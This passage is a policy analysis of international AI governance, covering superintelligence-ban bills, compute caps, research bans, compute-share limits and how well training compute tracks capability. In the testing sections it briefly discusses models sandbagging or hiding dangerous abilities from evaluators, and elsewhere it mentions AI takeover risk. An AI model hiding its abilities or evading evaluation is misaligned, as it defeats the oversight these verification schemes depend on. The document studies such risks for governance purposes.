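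The bill would therefore also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which regulators could look for earlier. A precursor is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The bill lists six and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

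Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that these traits describe systems already in use. The sponsors themselves said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. It is unclear whether the doubling METR estimated counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but automating it is enough on its own. Deceiving humans seems just as broad a trait, since a model that can bluff at poker has it.

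This is the same problem as Nevada's, with much heavier penalties. The closest Casar came to a reply, according to Roll Call, was saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and speaking hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That leaves room for specialised tools but does not show that today's leading general-purpose models would remain legal. The sponsors may not mind, because they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and a broad definition serves that purpose better.

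The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more general defence, quoted here from a supporter's Resistbot petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The Sherman Act, the basis of US antitrust law, supports his first point. It simply declares combinations "in restraint of trade" illegal, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites it as a successful rule that pursues its purpose directly.

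But American courts have had more than a century to decide what restrains trade, and companies have to accept their rulings. Rival states have no such court for AI. If the United States and China both promised not to build systems that "greatly accelerate" research, each could interpret the phrase leniently for its own laboratories and strictly for the other's. A treaty therefore needs either more precise wording than a domestic law or a body whose interpretations both sides accept.

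The choice between prohibiting a danger directly and prohibiting a proxy for it is partly a matter of degree, because making a direct rule more precise also makes it more like a proxy. The parties could define "greatly" as doubling the rate of progress on an agreed set of benchmarks, but developers could then neglect those benchmarks while improving at other things, and the benchmarks would become outdated. Even so, this measure would be closer to the danger than a count of arithmetic operations is.

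In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Its drafters would still have to define the term, which the September bill uses once without a definition. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the September bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The September bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such employees would be among the first to notice a breach, which gives some weight to the argument that insiders would help defend a prohibition that names what it bans.

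### What an imperfect test can establish

Even if the parties agree on a definition, they still have to find out whether a model has the prohibited ability, and tests can understate what it can do because of poor prompting or sandbagging. A developer could also present a model that fails every dangerous task and later restore the ability with further training or better tools. The US bill's phrase about easy modification covers this last case, but testers would have to try modifying the model themselves to apply it.

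Advocates can reply that an imperfect test is still informative. In an invented example, inspectors think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can help design a biological weapon. Their test detects this ability in 60 per cent of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that don't. If the result is positive, the probability that the model has the ability rises to about 84 per cent. If the result is negative, the probability falls to about 15 per cent, which is still worryingly high.

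A second test that also finds nothing would lower the figure to about 7 per cent, but only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A model that hides an ability from one team will probably hide it from the next, so repeated tests that find nothing may add little evidence that the ability is absent.

Even a test of this quality can deter cheating. In the two-state example, ignoring false alarms, a state did at least as well by complying once the chance of detection reached 50 per cent. A test that catches 60 per cent of dangerous models meets that standard if inspectors have the model. If a state can hide the model from them a third of the time, the chance of detection falls to 40 per cent and the state does better by cheating. The parties to a capability ban therefore still need a way to find hidden models, and most available methods involve looking for the hardware. Van der Geest,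 too, would combine compute thresholds with capability evaluations and assessments of real-world effects.

### The heads-of-state call

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, endorsed a joint statement on frontier AI, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, were not on the original list.

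The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but did not propose prohibiting any particular system. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

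Under that last proposal, a dangerous capability would trigger a meeting instead of a penalty, which makes weak evidence more useful. If a test result leaves a 15 per cent chance that a model can help make a biological weapon, a government would hardly accuse a rival of breaking a treaty, because a false accusation could end the agreement. But it might well ask for a meeting, since a false alarm would waste some diplomatic effort and perhaps cause some embarrassment. However, a meeting restrains nobody unless the states that attend it then agree to do something.

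The leaders left the thresholds undefined. In November, participants at a meeting in Paris cited the leaders' call and committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Common technical standards would support the framework, as would evaluation methods that keep pace with the models. States will need something like this before they can agree that a model has crossed a threshold.

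Brakel welcomed the September call as a first step but wanted governments to go further. Besides the immediate limit on self-improvement, Brakel asked them to invest more in hardware verification technology, so that a future agreement could include both China and the United States.

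## The case for combining checkable limits with broader obligations

A layered agreement combines a limit that inspectors can check, usually on compute, with a broader obligation that requires judgment, such as a promise not to do dangerous research. Its advocates doubt that either part would last long alone. A compute cap becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve, and a ban on dangerous systems is hard to enforce without knowing where the computing is. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on an account of compute. Otherwise a developer could follow the rules on the machines that auditors can see and break them on the rest. Even rules about safety tests need such an account, because a developer that fails a test has to stop, and somebody has to confirm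 that it did.

Agreements that combine checkable limits with broader obligations differ in how much they rely on each. The more an agreement relies on the checkable limits, the more of it would survive if the broader obligations, which require judgement, failed.

### Compute as a filter

The simplest design uses training compute to choose which models need testing. Inspectors count the FLOP used in training, and when a run crosses a threshold, the developer must submit the model to evaluators, who judge what it can do. Crossing the threshold breaks no rule, but the evaluation result determines whether the developer may release the model, must add safeguards or must stop. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter works this way.

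The exact threshold matters less for a filter than for a ban, because setting it too low leads to some unnecessary tests rather than stopping harmless work. A filter can also catch dangers that the negotiators did not foresee. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. A treaty can't list those abilities in advance, but evaluators who examine every very large model might find them.

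Filtering by size also makes an alarm more likely to be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train 20 very large models a year, of which 6 are dangerous, and 2,000 small ones, of which 2 are dangerous. Evaluators use the test from the earlier example, which detects 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If they test only the large models, they can expect about four correct alarms and fewer than one false one. Testing the small models too would add about one correct alarm and 100 false ones. But the filter leaves the two dangerous small models unexamined.

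The design has the weaknesses of capability testing, including sandbagging and late warning. Between rival states, the hardest problem may be choosing the evaluators. If the two governments cannot agree on who runs the tests or what counts as passing, neither has to act on a report that a system has crossed the threshold.

### A cap on training and a ban on research

Scher and colleagues rely much more on the count. Their draft agreement of November 2025 is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and it sets two thresholds for training. It also forbids anyone to keep computing power outside a monitored site if it exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025).

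| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than four years |

If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed, sixteen chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred times as long. The largest cluster that a state could legally keep out of inspectors' sight would therefore need about four years to reach the size of a prohibited run.

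The thresholds are low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the draft would prohibit training new models with that much compute, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, because once one exists, an agreement would also have to control inference, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

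The draft also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Its drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and know that it is harder to check than training. They include it because the compute cap would otherwise become less effective as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that required 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement was signed. Sixteen unmonitored chips could complete the smaller run in two weeks, although the draft was supposed to ensure that reaching that capability would take them four years.

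Governments could keep lowering the thresholds instead, but they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. Progress can also jump without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computation.

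Part of the research ban protects the count directly. If developers could link small clusters without losing efficiency, a hundred sites with 16 chips each could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. The agreement might therefore prohibit research on training across scattered sites.

At first, the compute limits provide most of the protection. A government that expected its rival to ignore the research ban would still be protected for a few years, so the agreement could pass a test that assumes the other side breaks every uncheckable clause. But over decades, the halt would depend increasingly on the research ban.

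### How inspectors might check a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help with such restrictions, without deciding which research to prohibit. Eight are for secret projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, such as AI companies, and five are for the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to stop the spread of methods and of models that can do AI research. The paper marks those three, and two others, as something other than verification in the usual sense.

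Several mechanisms have precedents. US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Other mechanisms need more development. An AI system might read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contains prohibited work, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to check that the review covered the right code and that nobody had tricked the system. Scher also lists lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability as a screening tool.

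Monitoring checkable limits can help show whether developers are meeting broader obligations, such as a ban on certain research. At monitored sites, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, because a new method would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research. Evaluators could also look for models that perform better than known methods can explain.

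The main obstacle is that much AI research needs little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. Measured as total computation, the figure is about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in three days. A cluster of that size is half of what the draft agreement allows outside monitored sites, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

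However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A hidden team could come up with promising methods but would need more chips to find out which ones matter, which would make the team easier to detect. Monitoring is also easier because few people can do this work, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. That advantage will shrink as AI takes over research, because software is easier to copy and hide than scientists are, although monitoring software closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

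A research ban could make the compute cap last much longer even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 42 years instead of about four. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

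The ban is weakest against a secret government programme. Criminal law deters companies and independent academics, but it is unlikely to deter a team working on its own state's orders. The ban can still deprive such a team of published advances, so it has to make more of the discoveries itself.

### Capping the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes leaving research legal but limiting how much computing companies devote to it. Like IFP's proposal, this would move chips towards customers and safety work, but Dean and Larsen explain how to account for the computing.

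A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, who or what started it, and details such as the code, data or model. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it had classed as something other than capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with an example of a company before and after it cuts capabilities research.

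| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Auditors can count the company's total chip-hours, but these percentages depend mostly on how somebody classified each job. To make the classification harder to abuse, Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer.

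Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the cap. They largely ignore activities that use little compute, and they do not think anyone can measure exactly what improves capabilities. If auditors struggle with the distinctions, Westover and Sheffield would remove some of the exemptions for safety work and product development. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, but then the company could not use the compute freed by the cap for safety work.

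Harack and colleagues' doubts about classifying workloads apply here too, but Dean and Larsen's proposal would give auditors more evidence than hardware-use data would, since the logs link each job to its code, its data and the person or AI agent that started it. They concede that the basic version could not withstand companies determined to cheat. A company might do research on computing that the accounts omit, or describe research as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat.

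If that means six points of a company's total compute, a firm that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than a 15 per cent cap would allow. The designers estimated the figure rather than measuring it in a trial. Larsen and Dean, introducing the proposal on their organisation's blog, say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They also designed it for companies, which can face penalties for false disclosures. A government that falsified its accounts under a treaty would be at less risk of punishment by the courts.

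How much a cap would slow progress depends on who does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The cut from 66 to 20 per cent leaves a company with about 30 per cent of its earlier research compute. If labour stays the same, the model implies that progress falls to about 58 per cent of its former rate. If AI agents supply the labour and run on the same capped compute, both inputs shrink and progress falls to about 30 per cent. The cap would therefore slow progress more once AI does most of the research, which is when the cap's supporters most want a slowdown.

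A cap on a share doesn't limit the absolute amount, however. Once the company's total computing has grown 3.3-fold, 20 per cent of it equals what the company used for capabilities research before the cut. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that does AI research improves very rapidly. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable, such as the agreement that Scher's institute proposes.

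*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also recommends layered limits on companies' research compute, starting with a hard cap. It argues that moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training would do more damage. According to Lifland, researchers would keep improving their methods during a pause in training, so capabilities could jump when training resumed, and a rival could steal the unused advances in the meantime.

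### From compute shares to a limit on risk

Dean, Larsen and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. In August 2026, the group's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for regulating American companies, ranging from simple rules the government could impose quickly to better ones that are harder to carry out.

| Option | What auditors count | What they have to judge |
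|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether all active compute serves outside customers | Very little |
| Minimum shares | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Whether customer work feeds back into research |
| Older models only for AI research | The age of each model, for example at least nine months | Whether a model's activity counts as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Very little | The chance that a company's work causes a catastrophe |

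The rule on minimum shares avoids some of the classification problem by requiring companies to publish their safety research, including most of the code. A company that used this computing to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors could then mostly check whether the work was public instead of deciding whether it was really about safety. But companies might keep their best methods out of these experiments, which would make the research less useful. AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

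An economic model suggests that such a minimum could reduce risk by much of the amount a cap would. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In one version, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. If the initial chance is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Both results come within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. They depend on the assumption that more safety research makes AI safer, and on how far regulators are willing to reduce service to customers.

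AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, and it calls the other options "imperfect proxies" for doing so. Independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below a maximum. The group's example of a maximum is an average of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year and a half, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The group calls that figure enormously high, but its example assumes a 75 per cent chance if companies proceed at full speed.

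A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer method, while a compute cap would not. But no instrument can measure a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and assessors would face pressure from the companies. AI Futures Project concedes that a government could also use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Rival states would have even more reason to suspect each other's assessors of bias. A compute rule applies to every company equally, and cheating on it is easier to prove.

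The group recommends broadly similar rules for an international agreement, but expects the United States and China to demand more access and to find it harder to agree on auditors. States can also tamper with hardware in ways that companies probably would not. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until verification tools were ready. Building an international system might still be worthwhile, because it could slow development for years or decades. AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States paused alone.

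AI Futures Project had already described such a system in *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends and calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios in July 2026 that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, governments first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training, probably by verifying that chips run only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Data centres that serve customers stay private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In case the agreement breaks down, each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing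 if it is willing to lose its own.

Better methods weaken a compute limit. The Scher draft responds by banning research into them, while Plan A allows that research in the open. Openness lets governments see how fast methods are improving and adjust the limits, but it also lets anyone with a hidden cluster use each new method to do more with the same chips. Plan A therefore depends more on finding secret computing, while the draft depends more on finding secret research.

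### If the harder layer causes disputes

Critics can object that obligations requiring judgement put the checkable limits at risk. A research ban invites accusations that nobody can settle, and a government that leaves the agreement over such an accusation also ends the compute limits, which were working. If disputes over the research clause add a 10 per cent chance of a return to racing, the expected value of restraint in the two-state example falls from 3 to 2.8. To make up for that, the clause would have to raise the value of a surviving agreement from 3 to more than about 3.2.

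The danger is serious if collapse is the main threat. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes secret projects and the breakdown of the deal as major risks of a slowdown, with breakdown the larger and more neglected of the two. One reason is that an agreement leaves states with large stocks of computing power that they have not been using for research. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of it to research at once and advance very quickly.

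Negotiators can reduce this danger by attaching different consequences to each layer. Exceeding a compute limit could lead to sanctions, while suspicion about research would lead to an interview, a short-notice inspection or a meeting of the kind the heads of state proposed in September. This works only if both governments can tolerate some unresolved suspicion, which is easier while the compute limits still provide protection of their own.

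Leaving out the research clause would still leave the compute limits at risk. If every party complied but models below the threshold became steadily more dangerous, governments would lose their reason to stay in the agreement. However, critics of the clause have a good case when an agreement is meant to last only two or three years, because the cap may not become much less effective in that time and the clause would mainly add disputes.

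### If only the countable part survives

Governments might also adopt the numerical limits and neglect everything else. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says limits on compute and other inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but considers them fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before proceeding and with limits on how much progress developers may make at a time.

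Even detailed plans tend to be most complete about things that can be counted. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would make computing visible and hold each other's data centres at risk, but contains no decision procedures. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way Plan A's governments decide on rules. Shared information would help them, but it leaves the objection largely unanswered, because two governments can read the same research and still disagree about whether to allow the next training run.

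One remedy is to withhold something the parties want until they agree on the harder rules. In Plan A, training stays paused until governments have agreed on research transparency, so those eager to resume have a reason to finish negotiating, but they could also quit for the same reason. Scher and colleagues suggest building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is easier to start, but governments could stop at an early stage and treat it as the whole agreement.

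How much an agreement would lose without its harder-to-check layer depends on the design. If a filter lost its evaluations, governments would still have a register of large training runs, which could warn them of a rival's progress but would not restrain anyone. The Scher draft would still limit training, though the limit would weaken over several years. A cap on research shares would lose nearly all its effect, because total chip-hours do not show how many went into making AI more capable.

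## How well training compute tracks what AI systems can do

A limit on training compute protects states only while the models trained within it remain less capable than the models those states fear. Advocates of limiting what rivals can verify expect this to hold long enough for the limit to be useful, while advocates of prohibiting capabilities directly expect it to fail sooner. Much of the disagreement is about how much training compute a given ability requires and how quickly that amount falls, which researchers can try to measure.

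### Why more compute makes better models

When developers train models of one design with more and more compute, the models' errors in predicting text fall along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

prediction error = E + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured b at 0.093 in small language models. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining error above E.

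Models that predict better usually score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times as much compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. With that increase, a model that scored 50 per cent would be expected to score about 69 per cent.

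Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance among the best models, but only 32 per cent across all 809 models they studied. Some developers used compute far more efficiently than others, and efficiency also varied widely among a single company's models. After adjusting for developer and release date, the researchers found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

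Compute is therefore a fairly good way to pick out the strongest models of a given period, which is enough for a filter. A cap also requires that the same number of operations produce roughly the same capability several years later. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is weak evidence of that. Compute dominated partly because the best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold during the study, while improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. A treaty that froze compute would remove the larger source of progress, but the shared improvements would continue.

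### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers usually express algorithmic efficiency as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold fall per year, which matches the estimate in a well-known 2024 Epoch AI study by Ho and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which reports that study, concluded that efficiency had contributed less to progress over the previous decade than the growth of compute. At a threefold fall per year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ FLOP in about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100).

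Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell sixfold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Gundlach and colleagues, however, rebuilt past progress from experiments on individual innovations and arrived at a lower figure than the 2024 study.

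| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The estimates vary so much because developers seldom publish their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy. The estimates also depend on the method. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute, then attributed the rest to better techniques. One family implied an efficiency gain of 4 times a year and another implied 20.

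The estimates also measure somewhat different things. MIRI's figure describes how fast developers catch up with an existing capability, and Epoch AI reports that its author's overall guess is closer to 20-fold. The catch-up rate matters more for a treaty that aims to stop dangerous models from spreading, while progress at the frontier matters more for one that aims to stop anyone from building a more capable model than today's best. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed the same, better methods would raise frontier capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with a recent pace of 0.55 points with growing compute. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would slow progress by a little under half, although the estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

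Some of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment from September 2026 that compared 2019 model designs and training data with more recent ones. The results suggest that better extraction and selection of text contributed most of the progress, though the article calls that reading naive. If that reading is even partly right, a research ban covering only algorithms would miss an important cause of the drift.

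### Sudden jumps

A yearly average hides jumps, such as the 7.2-fold saving in compute that an estimate cited earlier credits to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this saving grows with the size of the training run, so no single number describes it. They trained both transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating these results to the larger models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

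At a steady threefold improvement each year, a 77-fold saving in training compute would take about four years. If a single innovation produced that saving at once, a compute threshold that fell on a fixed schedule would be four years out of date. Inspectors might not anticipate this, since an innovation that saves a lot of compute at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

A more recent jump came from changes to post-training, which follows the long first stage of training, called pre-training. Post-training includes reasoning training, in which the developer reinforces the step-by-step reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained this way, in 2024. It scored 77 per cent on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on.

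Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on science and mathematics benchmarks, whereas o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o. The estimate is rough, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the two models are related. The gains were also uneven, with essentially none on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. Still, frontier capabilities have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, and the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

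Most compute thresholds count operations in pre-training and post-training equally. This did little harm when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total. Epoch AI, in an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, explains that an operation spent on reasoning training now often adds much more capability than one spent on further pre-training. A treaty could give reasoning-training operations more weight, but nobody knows the right weights, and they probably depend on how capable the model was before that training.

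A training-compute threshold set between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have prohibited the weaker model, GPT-4.5, and allowed GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If compute raised scores at the average rate seen in the Llama families, closing that gap by scaling alone would have taken nearly 30 times as much compute.

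### Thinking longer and learning from stronger models

A developer can also get better results from a trained model, without any more training compute, by using more compute at inference. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 60 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. Repeated attempts work well for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and less well where checking requires an expensive experiment.

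*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more inference. The available measurements point to a smaller effect. When Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude, longer thinking accounted for a factor of about three in the tenfold gain from reasoning, and it used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. Developers can also add abilities without any training by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment.

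Inference uses compute every time a model runs, whereas training uses it once. A state that relied on inference to get around a training cap would therefore need many chips for as long as it used the model. This would make it harder to run millions of AI workers at once, but it would not protect against weapon design if a few hundred good answers were enough.

Distillation weakens a compute threshold in a different way. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which give the student richer guidance than ordinary text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's measured performance with 3 per cent of the original training compute. The threshold usually covers only the student's training run, and excludes the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs, although much of what the student learns comes from the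 teacher.

If the same ratio held for modern models, which is uncertain, a state that had a teacher model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP before a treaty began could produce a nearly as capable student with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a cap of 10²⁵. The student would not normally surpass its teacher, so distillation is a serious problem for an agreement meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading, but a smaller one for an agreement meant to prevent new capabilities.

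Developers can also use a strong model to write synthetic training data for another. Producing this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this compute towards its threshold, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not. Epoch AI points out that models now also filter data, grade answers and build practice environments for other models, and it is hard to tell which of these operations belong to which training run.

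### Evidence that scale still matters

Gundlach and colleagues offer the best reason to think that a cap would remain more effective than the yearly estimates suggest. They reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attributed 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help mainly in large training runs. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together might have raised efficiency just 20-fold.

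On this account, part of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from growth in compute, which lets developers get more from a few old ideas. A cap on training compute would then slow the rise in what a given amount of compute can achieve, as well as slowing training itself. Developers limited to small runs could not fully exploit the best methods and might not discover them at all.

The experiments behind this argument used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large runs are extrapolations. They also leave out reasoning training and rely on other people's estimates for improvements in data. More importantly for a treaty, the gains reach 3,360-fold at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still permit runs more than 70 times as large. Scale dependence therefore strengthens the case for very low thresholds, such as the Scher draft's, more than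 it strengthens the case for a cap near today's frontier.

Compute also remains concentrated among the companies with the strongest models. In September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the top three places in a ranking by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These sums cover far more than individual training runs. They suggest that the leading companies still have more total computing power than the rest, even when their models' final training runs do not use more compute. This is an argument for also limiting a state's chips or its research compute.

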